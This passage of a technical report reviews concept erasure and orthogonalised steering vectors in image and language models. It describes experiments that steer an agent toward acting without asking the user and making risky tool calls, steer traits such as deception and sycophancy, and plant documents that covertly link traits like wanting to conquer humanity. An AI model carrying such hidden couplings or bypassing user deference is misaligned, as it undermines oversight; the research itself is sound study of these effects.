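Both versions of LEACE prevent only linear classifiers from detecting the erased concept. After LEACE, the second number is 0.75 or −0.25 for photographs with a beard and 0.25 or 1.25 for those without, so a non-linear classifier can identify every beard. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) instead trains an orthogonal projection to make the whole distribution of activations the same with and without the concept. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of everything else. This method still damages correlated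 concepts at least as much as LEACE does, because a reading that is independent of z₁ is also uncorrelated with it.

### When erasure helps

Erasing an unwanted concept should do little damage when it is nearly uncorrelated with everything the user needs. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, studied such cases with document embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts. Search engines compare these vectors by dot product, so texts in the same language can seem similar even when they are about different topics. In embeddings of Swiss court summaries, the main axis of variation separated German from French almost perfectly.

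Fan and colleagues used LEACE to erase the language or source of each text. In one multilingual search task, which used court summaries, the matching text was the top result for 83 per cent of texts, up from 18 per cent before erasure. The summaries exist in several languages, so a summary's language is only weakly related to the case it describes, and the 1 − ρ² limit is close to 100 per cent.

Erasure also helped with sources that may well differ in subject matter. Fan and colleagues grouped congressional bills and newspaper articles by topic, and all ten embedding models they tried produced better groups after they had erased the source. In MiniLM, a small model, for example, the share of texts that belonged to the main topic of their group rose from 35 to 51 per cent. Performance on unrelated benchmarks did not suffer. They warn, however, that the projection can also change content correlated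 with the source.

### Collateral damage in image models

Developers of image generators also want to erase concepts, such as copyrighted characters or a living artist's style. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tested five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates pictures from text. These methods change the model's weights or add small trained components, so the 1 − ρ² limit doesn't apply to them directly. After erasing "cat", the researchers asked for pictures of other things and used a separate model to check whether each picture showed what they had asked for. The table gives the percentage that did.

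| Method | Cat | Lynx | Tiger | Panther | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| UCE | 47 | 69 | 90 | 68 | 100 |
| ESD | 14 | 75 | 94 | 42 | 100 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19 | 74 | 99 | 77 | 100 |
| MACE | 7 | 69 | 86 | 45 | 100 |
| Receler | 5 | 12 | 27 | 15 | 100 |

Every method of erasing cats also damaged the model's depictions of related animals, but houses and hot-air balloons were unaffected. Receler removed cats most thoroughly and did by far the most damage to the other animals. Correlation in the training data may not be the main cause of this damage, since cats and tigers look alike even if they seldom appear in the same picture. Amara and colleagues could partly protect tigers and panthers by adding them to a list of concepts to keep, but cats began to reappear as the list grew.

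Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, reduced the damage by changing the direction they erase. They work with the vectors that carry information from the prompt into the picture. Instead of erasing the whole vector t for a concept, they collect vectors for related concepts as the rows of a matrix B and erase along

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)^(−1)t,

where M is the number of related concepts. A large γ gives nearly the original direction t. A small γ shrinks the parts of t that the related concepts share, until d is nearly orthogonal to them. This is a form of forced orthogonality, and it deliberately leaves the shared part of the concept in the model.

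Upman and colleagues modified an existing erasure method. When they erased Snoopy, the new method removed him slightly more strongly than the older one, and it kept pictures of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and three other subjects closer to the originals. But when they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, the new method removed Mickey less completely. The score for how well the pictures matched Mickey's name was 26.6 before erasure, 19.9 with the older method and 22.6 with the new one.

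## Forcing steering vectors to be orthogonal

Before erasing a concept's direction, Upman and colleagues rotated it away from the directions of related concepts. Researchers who steer models similarly force whole sets of steering vectors to be orthogonal, hoping that each vector will then change only its own concept. Whether this works depends on the third premise of the argument for forced orthogonality, that later layers read a concept by plain projection onto its direction.

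### What one subtraction does

Let u and v again be the writing directions for "beard" and "necktie", both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. A researcher who wants to add a beard without a necktie subtracts from u its projection onto v. This leaves u − 0.6v, or (0.64, −0.48), a vector of length 0.8.

As shown earlier, such a subtraction removes a side effect of 0.6 if later layers read the other concept by plain projection, but it creates a side effect of −0.6 if they use the exact reading direction.

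Real layers may fall somewhere in between. Suppose the necktie reading is linear and scaled so that adding v raises it by 1, while adding u raises it by s. Adding u − 0.6v then changes it by s − 0.6, so the subtraction shrinks the side effect only if s is above 0.3, half the cosine. If s is lower, the new vector has a larger side effect in the opposite direction. Researchers can estimate s by steering with each vector separately and comparing the results, even if they don't know how later layers read the concept.

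The subtraction can also weaken the main effect. If we measure the beard reading by plain projection, adding u − 0.6v raises it by 0.64 instead of 1, or by 0.8 if we first rescale the vector to length 1. If we use the exact reading direction, adding u − 0.6v still raises the beard reading by 1.

### Orthogonalising a whole set

Sequential projection, or the Gram–Schmidt process, keeps the first vector, subtracts from the second its projection onto the first, and continues down the list. The result depends on the order. If "necktie" comes first, the process gives v and u − 0.6v. If "beard" comes first, it gives u and v − 0.6u. The vector that comes first keeps its direction, and the other turns by 37 degrees. *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (2025) contrasts this process with Löwdin's symmetric method, which puts the vectors into the columns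 of a matrix S and computes

E = S(SᵀS)^(−1/2).

The columns of E are orthogonal and have length 1, and reordering the original vectors only reorders the columns. In the example, u and v each turn outwards by 18 degrees, which gives multiples of u − ⅓v and v − ⅓u. *LOCU* (2026), a training method that balances a reward against several constraints, uses Löwdin's method because the result doesn't depend on the order of the vectors.

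The table shows the side effects of each pair of vectors. In the last two columns, the first number is the change in the necktie reading from adding the beard vector, and the second is the change in the beard reading from adding the necktie vector.

| Method | Beard vector | Necktie vector | Cosine | Side effects with plain projection | Side effects with exact reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | u | v | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0 |
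| Sequential, necktie first | u − 0.6v | v | 0 | 0, 0.6 | −0.6, 0 |
| Sequential, beard first | u | v − 0.6u | 0 | 0.6, 0 | 0, −0.6 |
| Symmetric | u − ⅓v | v − ⅓u | 0 | 0.27, 0.27 | −0.33, −0.33 |
| Each minus its projection onto the other's original | u − 0.6v | v − 0.6u | −0.6 | 0, 0 | −0.6, −0.6 |

Every orthogonal pair in the table has a side effect under both kinds of reading. Under plain projection, only the last row has no side effects, and its steering vectors have a cosine of −0.6. So the conclusion doesn't follow even if the third premise is true. To avoid side effects, each steering vector must be orthogonal to the other concept's reading direction, which is generally not the same as being orthogonal to the other steering vector.

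Orthogonalisation makes more sense when the overlap comes only from correlations in the sample. In the eight photographs from earlier, the model's directions u (beard) and v (necktie) are orthogonal, but the difference-in-means vectors are u + 0.5v and v + 0.5u. The symmetric method recovers u and v exactly. Sequential projection leaves the beard vector at u + 0.5v, which is still wrong, and turns the necktie vector into a multiple of v − 0.5u, so steering with it subtracts half a unit of beard for every unit of necktie it adds.

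Even the symmetric method is exact here only because beards and neckties are equally common. In the collection with 30 beards and 10 neckties, it reduces the unwanted beard component of the necktie vector from 0.56 to 0.14, but it overcorrects the beard vector, whose necktie component goes from 0.24 too high to 0.14 too low.

### A penalty on overlap

Erogullari and colleagues used a softer method, which lets the vectors keep some overlap if removing it would fit the data badly. They minimise

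fitting error + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where each row of C is one concept's vector and I is the identity matrix. The fitting error measures how well the vectors, together with the labels, account for the activations. If the rows have length 1, CCᵀ is the table of cosines, and the penalty is the sum of all squared cosines between different concepts. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 adds 0.72, since the table contains each pair twice, while a pair with a cosine of 0.1 adds only 0.02. The weight α sets the balance between fit and orthogonality. Researchers can also give chosen pairs a larger weight, β, to separate them more strictly.

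They tested the penalty on two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, using two datasets. On CelebA, the classifiers had to recognise blond hair. FunnyBirds contains the artificial birds mentioned earlier, which come in 50 kinds with labelled beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. They started with ordinary concept vectors and adjusted them over 300 passes through the data, with α at 0.01 or 0.1. The vectors became almost or completely orthogonal in every experiment.

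To check that the vectors still matched their concepts, the researchers measured how often a picture with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it. This score, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The average score usually rose at first, then settled slightly below where it had started. Some individual concepts changed more than the average. In VGG16 on CelebA, the score rose most for "pale skin", fell most for "young" and hardly changed for "black hair". Scores rose for some attributes and fell for others in both of the large groups of overlapping attributes, one associated with men and one with women.

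In another test on VGG16, Erogullari and colleagues started from random vectors and tried values of α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Small values slightly improved the average AUROC over no penalty. Between about 10⁻⁴ and 1, the vectors could be fully orthogonal and still score better than without the penalty. Above that range, the score collapsed. When α is extremely large, the fitting error hardly matters, so the method can return almost any orthogonal directions, whether or not they match the concepts.

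AUROC measures how well a vector reads a concept, not how well it steers. The exact reading direction for beards is a multiple of u − 0.6v, so moving the beard vector away from the necktie vector can raise AUROC even if the model's writing directions overlap. The early rise in AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the vectors got closer to those writing directions.

The penalty also applies to concepts that cannot vary separately. CelebA has labels for both "no beard" and "goatee", which exclude each other because a goatee is a beard. Their vectors should point in somewhat opposite directions, but the full penalty pushes their cosine towards zero. The loss for "young" might have a similar cause, since gray hair and baldness are real evidence of age.

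### Adding neckties and removing timestamps

The necktie pictures at the start of the report came from a diffusion autoencoder, a generative model that another group had already trained on CelebA. Erogullari and colleagues computed both kinds of vector at its narrowest layer and added them in steps of increasing size. They judged the results by looking at examples and did not count how often each unwanted attribute appeared.

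In their timestamp experiment, they printed a timestamp on 40 per cent of the photographs of blond people and 0.5 per cent of the others, and trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair, so that it learned to rely on the timestamp. They also added a white box to half the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Then they projected the timestamp vector out of the activations and tested the classifier on clean photographs and on timestamped ones.

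With the ordinary vector, accuracy improved only slightly on the stamped photographs and fell considerably on the clean ones. With the orthogonalised vector, the classifier did well on both. Here α was 1 and β was 100.

The ordinary vector probably did so much damage because timestamps were far more common on photographs of blond people, so the vector also had a large component for blond hair, which the classifier is supposed to detect. Orthogonalisation against the "blond hair" vector would reduce this component. Computing the timestamp vector from blond photographs alone, as in the earlier melanoma example, would also reduce it and needs no penalty. Erogullari and colleagues compared their method only with the ordinary vector, so their experiment shows that orthogonalisation can repair a badly mixed vector, but not whether it works better than measuring the vector more carefully.

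### Weaker steering of personality

Results for language models are less favourable. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, computed difference-in-means vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.68 for extraversion and openness to −0.55 for agreeableness and neuroticism. Extraversion and conscientiousness were almost orthogonal, at 0.04.

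When the researchers forced all five vectors to be orthogonal, steering became much weaker, though they give no figures. Their explanation is that the traits share some meaning that the model needs to respond coherently, and that removing it pushes the activations outside their usual range. So they orthogonalised only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. In their table, only extraversion and openness exceed that threshold, though more pairs would qualify if strongly negative cosines also counted.

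Geometry alone accounts for some of the loss. The published cosines imply that removing the openness vector's projection onto the space spanned by the other four would leave a vector with a cosine of only 0.65 with the original. If the steering effect is proportional to the projection onto the original vector, a new vector of the same length would have 65 per cent of the effect.

Bhandari and colleagues also orthogonalised just agreeableness and openness, whose cosine is 0.37, and report that the results dropped significantly. By this calculation, projection should reduce the main effect by only 7 per cent after rescaling. The component the two vectors share therefore seems to matter more for steering than its length suggests, which supports the researchers' explanation.

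### A cosine of 0.60 with a small side effect

Overlapping vectors don't necessarily cause large side effects. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait, such as "nervous" and "calm". They describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal, but some pairs overlap strongly. The cosine is 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable" and 0.60 between "nervous" and "careless".

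They added only the "nervous" vector and had another language model score the answers for both traits from 0 to 100.

| Vector added | Strength | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Nervous | 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Nervous | 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |
| Careless | 1 | – | 83.8 |
| Careless | 2 | – | 96.2 |

At strength 2, the "nervous" vector raised the nervous score by 83.8 points and the careless score by 15.4, or 18 per cent as much. The last two rows, from a separate test by Feng and colleagues, allow a more direct check of the third premise. If the two vectors are about equally long, adding "nervous" at strength 2 moves the activation 1.2 units along "careless". Adding one unit of the "careless" vector itself gave a careless score of 83.8, so under plain projection the "nervous" vector should have produced a score at least that high, but the score was 18.2.

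Orthogonalising the "nervous" vector would probably overcorrect. At strength 1, the vector raised the careless score by 7.7 points, compared with 81.0 for the "careless" vector, so s is roughly 0.1. Even at strength 2, s is below 0.2, and by the rule at the start of this section, subtraction helps only above 0.3. These estimates are rough because the scores don't rise linearly and the vectors may differ in length. An overcorrection would also be hard to see because the careless score starts at 2.8 and has almost no room to fall.

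The two vectors had opposite effects on safety. Without steering, the model gave unsafe answers to 25.3 per cent of the harmful requests in a standard test. Adding the "careless" vector raised this to 29.1 per cent, and adding the "nervous" vector lowered it to 21.1 per cent.

Side effects were also additive. The "inventive" vector raised the careless score by 0.7 points and the "nervous" vector raised it by 7.7. Adding both vectors together gave a score of 11.2, exactly the baseline of 2.8 plus the two increases. At least at this strength, a developer could therefore estimate such a side effect beforehand and compensate for it without making the vectors orthogonal.

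### Several traits at once

Interference is more serious when one adds several vectors. Under plain projection, adding u and v raises each reading by 1.6, while adding u and subtracting v changes each by only 0.4 in the intended direction. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered the open model Qwen3-8B with every pair of 19 traits, without orthogonalising the vectors. Both traits stayed strong in 64 of the 171 pairs. In 67 pairs one trait dominated, and in 40 both became much weaker than when steered alone.

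All 40 failures were among the 120 pairs in which the model showed neither trait strongly by default. However, Zeng and colleagues added both vectors at the highest strength they had tried and ran no control with random vectors of the same length, so some of the failures may simply come from changing the activations too much.

### Rotation in a shared subspace

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, replace the addition of several vectors with a single rotation:

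1. For each trait, they take the difference-in-means vector and a second direction, which captures the main remaining variation between paired examples.
2. They find a set of orthogonal directions that spans the same subspace as all of these vectors together.
3. As the model generates each token, they read each trait by projecting the activation onto its difference-in-means vector. A trait with a negative reading gets a weight equal to the size of that reading, and the other traits get zero.
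4. They add up the difference-in-means vectors with these weights to get a target direction.
5. They turn the part of the activation inside the subspace until it points along the target. Its length stays the same, and so does everything outside the subspace.

In a simplified version with only u and v, suppose the activation's component in their plane is (−1, −1). The beard reading is −1 and the necktie reading is −1.4, so the target is u + 1.4v. The rotation changes (−1, −1) to about (1.21, 0.74), which has the same length and gives readings of 1.21 and 1.31.

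In the name "Orthogonal Rotation-Based Intervention Technique", "orthogonal" describes only the coordinate axes of the subspace. The trait vectors keep their original angles, so they still overlap. The method avoids interference by choosing one target for all the traits.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested it on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One set of traits was deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. For pairs of these traits in Llama-3.2-3B, the average score on a scale from 0 to 10 was 1.76 without steering, 2.50 with added vectors and 4.03 with rotation. Answers were about equally coherent with both methods. Rotation's advantage was smaller for tones such as "casual" and "expert", and with three tones at once, adding vectors scored slightly higher in two of the three models.

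The researchers also compared simpler ways of combining rotations. One variant rotated towards each trait in turn and kept only the part of each later change that was perpendicular to the previous trait's plane, much like sequential projection. When this variant combined empathy and sycophancy, the empathy score rose from 6.75 to 7.56 or 7.25, depending on the order, but the sycophancy score stayed at about 2 in both orders. The joint rotation reached 8.75 for empathy and 3.44 for sycophancy.

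The shared subspace may not explain all of the improvement. After the rotation, the full method also adds a multiple of each trait's vector, an optional step that the simpler variants lacked. Across all trait pairs in Qwen-2.5-7B, the average score was about 1.7 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone, and 3.51 with rotation and the added vectors. More than half of the improvement therefore came from adding vectors that had not been made orthogonal to each other.

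### Fitting each vector after the others

In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering vectors fail in combination because researchers fit each one to an unsteered model, so the second no longer suits the activations once the first has changed them. To address this, they fit a linear probe for the first trait and use its weights as a steering vector. They then steer the model with that vector at random strengths and fit the second trait's probe to a mixture of steered and unsteered activations. They repeat this process for each further trait.

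A simple case shows why this reduces overlap. Suppose that u is the first steering vector and that examples with and without the second trait differ by v on average, with noise of variance 1 in every direction. Steering at random strengths adds variance τ² along u, and a least-squares probe for the second trait then points along

(0.6/(1 + τ²), 0.8).

Without steering, the probe is v. When τ is 3, the probe is (0.06, 0.8), which is nearly orthogonal to u. As τ grows, the random strengths make u less useful for prediction, and the probe approaches (0, 0.8), the same vector that sequential projection gives. The result still depends on the order of the traits, and a probe that gives u no weight may not be a good steering vector.

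Hoppe and colleagues found that sequential fitting greatly reduced the cosines between their five personality vectors. They then tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at once. The table gives trait scores from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and a sharp rise usually means the text is becoming incoherent.

| Method | Extraversion (goal: up) | Neuroticism (goal: up) | Agreeableness (goal: down) | Perplexity |
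|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors fitted separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors fitted in sequence | 4.20 | 4.1 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Random choice of layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Vectors fitted in sequence changed all three traits much more, with less damage to the text. But the choice of layers mattered about as much, since steering at random layers had almost no useful effect. The comparison also lacks vectors fitted separately and then made orthogonal by projection, so it can't show whether the benefit comes from the smaller overlap or from fitting the probes to steered activations.

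### Comparing the measurements

Bhandari and colleagues found that making steering vectors orthogonal weakened steering, while Hoppe and colleagues found that nearly orthogonal vectors worked better. These results seem to contradict each other, since both groups steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and took examples from the same personality dataset. The difference may come from the task. Bhandari's group steered one trait at a time and scored that trait, so if the part the vectors shared helped, removing it lowered the score. Hoppe's group steered three traits together, where shared parts can reinforce or cancel each other. Hoppe's group also refitted the vectors, while Bhandari's group changed existing ones.

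| Study | Treatment of overlap | Traits or attributes steered together | Evidence on side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erogullari and colleagues, neckties | Penalty | One | Example pictures |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Strict, then only for strong overlap | One | Cosines between vectors |
| Feng and colleagues | None | One or two | Scores for a correlated trait |
| Ghasemi and colleagues | Joint rotation, angles unchanged | One to five | Coherence and general abilities |
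| Hoppe and colleagues | Sequential fitting | Three | Scores for all five traits in one profile |

None of these studies compared the side effects of the same language-model vectors before and after orthogonalisation while keeping the main effect equal. The main effect needs to be equal because weaker steering usually has smaller side effects too. In Feng and colleagues' test, halving the strength of the "nervous" vector without changing its direction halved its side effect on carelessness from 15.4 to 7.7 points.

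## Orthogonal directions whose behaviours stay linked

Steering a model along one concept's direction can change how it expresses another concept even when the two directions are orthogonal, contrary to the argument for forced orthogonality. A steering vector affects the output only through the layers after it, and these layers can turn two orthogonal changes into similar ones. In two studies from 2026, vectors with little or no overlap still changed the same behaviours.

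### What later layers do to right angles

Suppose a researcher adds one of two orthogonal unit vectors, u or v, at a middle layer. For small changes, the later layers act roughly like a matrix J, so the effects on the output are Ju and Jv. Their dot product is uᵀJᵀJv, which can be nonzero even though u and v are orthogonal.

One cause is normalisation, the rescaling of each activation x to a standard length before most steps. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives its effect on a small change: normalisation removes the change's projection onto x and multiplies the rest by a constant. If x points along (1, 1), a small change along (1, 0) becomes a change along (0.5, −0.5), and a small change along (0, 1) becomes one along (−0.5, 0.5). The two orthogonal changes now point in opposite directions. This is an extreme case. If u and v have cosines a and b with x, their cosine after normalisation is

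−ab / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

which is −0.33 when a and b are both 0.5, but only −0.01 when both are 0.1.

Non-linear layers can have a larger effect. Such a layer adds its neurons' output to the activation it receives. Suppose one neuron responds equally to u and v and adds 3w for each unit of either, where w has length 1 and is orthogonal to both. Steering by one unit along u or v then changes the activation by u + 3w or v + 3w, and these two changes have a cosine of 0.9. Neurons also have thresholds, and if this one responds only to a large enough change, the two changes stay orthogonal under weak steering but not under strong steering.

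Attention can also give two orthogonal vectors similar effects. If adding either vector makes an attention head give more weight to the same earlier word, the head copies more of that word's information forward in both cases.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to report when vectors had been added to its activations, then tracked the added vectors through later layers. The vectors for 18 concepts had cosines of about 0.2 with a shared direction at layer 28, where they were added, and about 0.75 by layer 41. If the parts of the vectors outside that direction are unrelated to each other, the cosine between two concepts rose from about 0.04 to 0.56. Some convergence was to be expected, because the fine-tuning had rewarded the same kind of report for every concept.

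Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found convergence without such training. They trained a separate steering vector for each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model to improve its mathematics. An early vector's effect, as it passed through later layers, was nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained for those layers. Yet at the final layer, the average changes caused by different vectors had cosines of at least 0.75, except for the change caused by the last layer's own vector. Not all orthogonal vectors are interchangeable, however. Replacements trained to be orthogonal to the original vectors at layers 14 and 15 worked less well.

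Different vectors can also have the same effect. If Jv₀ = 0, adding v₀ to a steering vector doesn't change the output, at least for small changes. If v and v₀ have length 1 and are at right angles, v + 10v₀ has a cosine of only 0.1 with v but the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* and compare two ways of computing vectors for traits such as formality and politeness. The cosines between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed little, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of at most about 0.25. This similarity is informative only if both vectors clearly steer the model, since two vectors that do nothing also have similar effects.

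Choosing a layer where the vectors are orthogonal doesn't avoid these problems. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the vectors for the same two tones could be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

### Five traits and one axis of agency

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to separately steer five traits of an AI agent running on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference to the user. For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe on the latents of a sparse autoencoder, then made a steering vector by summing the autoencoder's dictionary vectors, each multiplied by its probe weight. The largest cosine between any two steering vectors was 0.086.

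The model worked on 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78 per cent of its tool calls were requests for help. The table gives each vector's effect, relative to no steering, as Cohen's d. A risky call is one that runs code or writes a file.

| Vector added | Never asks the user | Number of other tool calls | Number of turns | Share of risky calls |
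|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Every vector, including the one for deference, made the model less likely to ask the user. No vector had its largest effect on its own trait. Yap concludes that the five vectors mainly move the model along one axis, from deferring to the user to acting independently.

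Orthogonal directions can influence the same behaviour even if later layers are linear. For example, five mutually orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with the same reading direction. If later layers use that direction to choose between asking and acting, all five vectors affect the choice.

The study's evidence for a shared axis is weaker than it appears in the table. A model that makes no tool calls counts as never asking the user. At a higher strength, the autonomy vector stopped all tool calls, which would count as perfect autonomy on this measure. Yap found that the persistence and risk vectors suppressed requests for help without replacing them with other actions, which probably explains the two values of 1.29. The autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors provide better evidence because they also increased the number of other tool calls. But these three vectors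 belong to different layers, so the cosines between them are hard to interpret. Only the tool-use and risk vectors share a layer. Their cosine is −0.065, but the risk vector merely suppresses behaviour. The study also had no control with random vectors of the same length.

The vectors still had some separate effects. With the autonomy vector, 48 per cent of tool calls ran code, which the unsteered model never did. At a higher strength, the tool-use vector led to web searches in 88 per cent of calls.

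### Traits linked by documents

Fine-tuning a model for one trait sometimes brings out another, as when training for warmth increases sycophancy. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls such a link a behavioural coupling and shows that ordinary-looking documents can create one.

They invented three characters with two traits each. For each character, they generated 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and stories, that describe both traits, and mixed them with about the same amount of ordinary web text. They trained a model to predict this text word by word, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first trait. One character, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees. After fine-tuning the model to name the owl as its favourite animal, they asked for its favourite tree.

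The second trait appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the character and the open model used (Qwen3.5-9B or gpt-oss-20B). It never appeared after training on the documents alone or fine-tuning on the first trait alone. The link was fairly specific. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on a similar trait that the documents didn't mention, such as a love of cats or eagles, the second trait appeared in at most 10 per cent of answers, compared with 49 to 93 per cent after fine-tuning on the first trait.

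The couplings also formed chains. The researchers added documents linking the second trait to a third, and used a language model to check that no document described both the first and the third. Fine-tuning on the first trait then produced the third in 64 to 100 per cent of answers. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B as percentages of answers.

| | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
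| First trait | Loves owls | Is fascinated by quantum mechanics | Explains science like a rubber duck |
| Second trait | Loves acacia trees | Wants to conquer humanity | Discourages human friendships |
| Third trait | Prefers the city of Gumi | Wants a giant structure built around the star Polaris | Recommends whisky as a present for classmates |
| Third trait after fine-tuning on the first | 100 | 71 | 64 |
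| Second trait after a prompt asking for the first | 56 | 47 | 45 |
| First trait after fine-tuning on the second | 100 | 97 | 0 |
| Second trait when steering towards the first, highest rate | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| The same, with the second trait's direction removed | 70 | 80 | 60 |

The last two rows test whether overlapping directions explain the coupling. Hahm and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector for each trait in the model that had read the documents. Steering with the first trait's vector also produced the second trait. They then made the two vectors orthogonal at that layer by subtracting from the first its projection onto the second. The new vector still produced the first trait in every answer at its best setting, and the second trait still appeared in up to 60 to 80 per cent of answers. In a model that had not read the documents, steering towards the first trait never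 produced the second.

These are the highest rates over all 32 layers and several strengths, with only ten answers for each combination. If the true rate were 40 per cent for every combination, about one in 100 would still score 80 per cent or more by chance. The best layers and strengths also shifted after the subtraction. The experiment therefore shows that the coupling survived, but not how much the subtraction weakened it.

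### What remains after the subtraction

The two traits of each character are causally separable, since a person can love owls without loving acacias. The model learned the link from text, and its behaviour didn't show the link until something brought out the first trait. So text can link two concepts inside a model in a way that the overlap between their measured directions doesn't fully capture.

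However, the instructions for writing the documents described a love of owls and acacias as the mark of Acaciawl, and added that those who prefer another animal also prefer another tree. Training on such documents is closer to teaching a rule than to showing a model a correlation like the one between beards and neckties. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training data produce similar couplings.

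Removing one measured direction also leaves other paths in place. Suppose the model represents owls, acacias and the character Acaciawl along orthogonal directions o, a and p of length 1, and the measured trait vectors are o + p and a + p. Subtracting the projection of the first onto the second gives

(o + p) − 0.5(a + p) = o + 0.5p − 0.5a.

Orthogonalising the vector leaves half of the character's direction in it. If a later layer adds 3a for each unit of p, the original vector raises "acacia" by 3 and the orthogonalised one still raises it by 1. The model's own output can also link the behaviours. If an answer begins in the style of a rubber duck, the model reads that opening as it continues, which may bring out the rest of Ducky's personality.

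A stricter experiment would remove the direction from the model's activations as well as from the steering vector. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the two approaches. The researchers steered what models reported about themselves, and about 65 per cent of the effect remained after they removed twelve "shortcut" directions from the steering vectors. Also removing those directions from the activations while the model answered nearly eliminated the effect, whereas removing twelve random directions left it intact. The results may differ because later layers recreated the directions missing from the steering vectors, or because the model needed those directions to answer such questions at all. The researchers also warn that an effect can survive the removal of each group of directions separately and still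 depend on all the groups together.

Hahm and colleagues blocked the coupling by training the model against the second trait before fine-tuning it on the first. The second trait then never appeared, while the first appeared in at least 98 per cent of answers. But this method requires knowing about the coupling in advance.

A 2025 study of refusal in language models also found that orthogonal directions can affect each other under intervention and proposed a stricter test of independence.

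### Training a model around orthogonal features

Orthogonality is more useful when the later layers have adapted to it. In *Superposition Without Interference*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlap between its dictionary vectors, inserted it in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the rest of the model. They then replaced the latent for one first name with the latent for another while the model solved arithmetic word problems. The new name appeared in 74.9 per cent of the solutions with the strongest penalty and in 62.2 per cent without a penalty. Arithmetic accuracy was about the same.

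The side effects changed less. The share of the original wording that remained after the swap rose from 0.763 to 0.773, and weaker penalties gave lower values than no penalty. Isolation was also easy in this task, because the name in a word problem doesn't affect the answer.

Miller and colleagues prove an upper bound on side effects that shrinks as the average squared cosine between features shrinks. Their proof assumes that the model reads each feature by plain projection, which is the third premise of the argument for forced orthogonality. Fine-tuning can change the later layers so that this assumption holds, but orthogonalising steering vectors for a finished model leaves those layers as they were.

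### Testing harmless traits for independence

Cosines between directions can't replace a test of behaviour. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model separately for each of 24 traits and measured how each fine-tuning changed its activations. All 276 pairwise cosines between these changes were positive, even for traits with opposite effects on behaviour, largely because every fine-tuning also moved the activations in a shared direction.

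Checking whether it matters which of two vectors, u and v, is applied first isn't a reliable test of independence either. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) applied two directions for moral judgements, one at layer 5 and the other at layer 10. Swapping the order made less difference than it did for most random pairs, and the researchers took this as evidence of independence. But about 8 of the 100 random pairs were even less sensitive to order. The test can also miss a link between the vectors. If the layers in between act like a matrix K, the two orders differ at layer 10 by (K − I)(u − v). This is zero whenever those layers pass both vectors on unchanged, even if a later neuron responds to both in the same way.

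A direct test is to steer one trait and measure the other. Formality and sentiment are convenient because automatic classifiers can score both. The researcher computes a formality vector, fixes the layer and a range of strengths in advance, and scores every answer on both traits. The prompts have to give the second trait a chance to appear; questions about animals, for example, would never have revealed Acaciawl's love of acacias.

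The second trait's score also needs room to rise and fall. In the test by Feng and colleagues, the careless score was already close to zero, so subtracting the "nervous" vector instead of adding it lowered the score by only 0.9 points. Prompts that produce middling scores for both traits avoid this problem.

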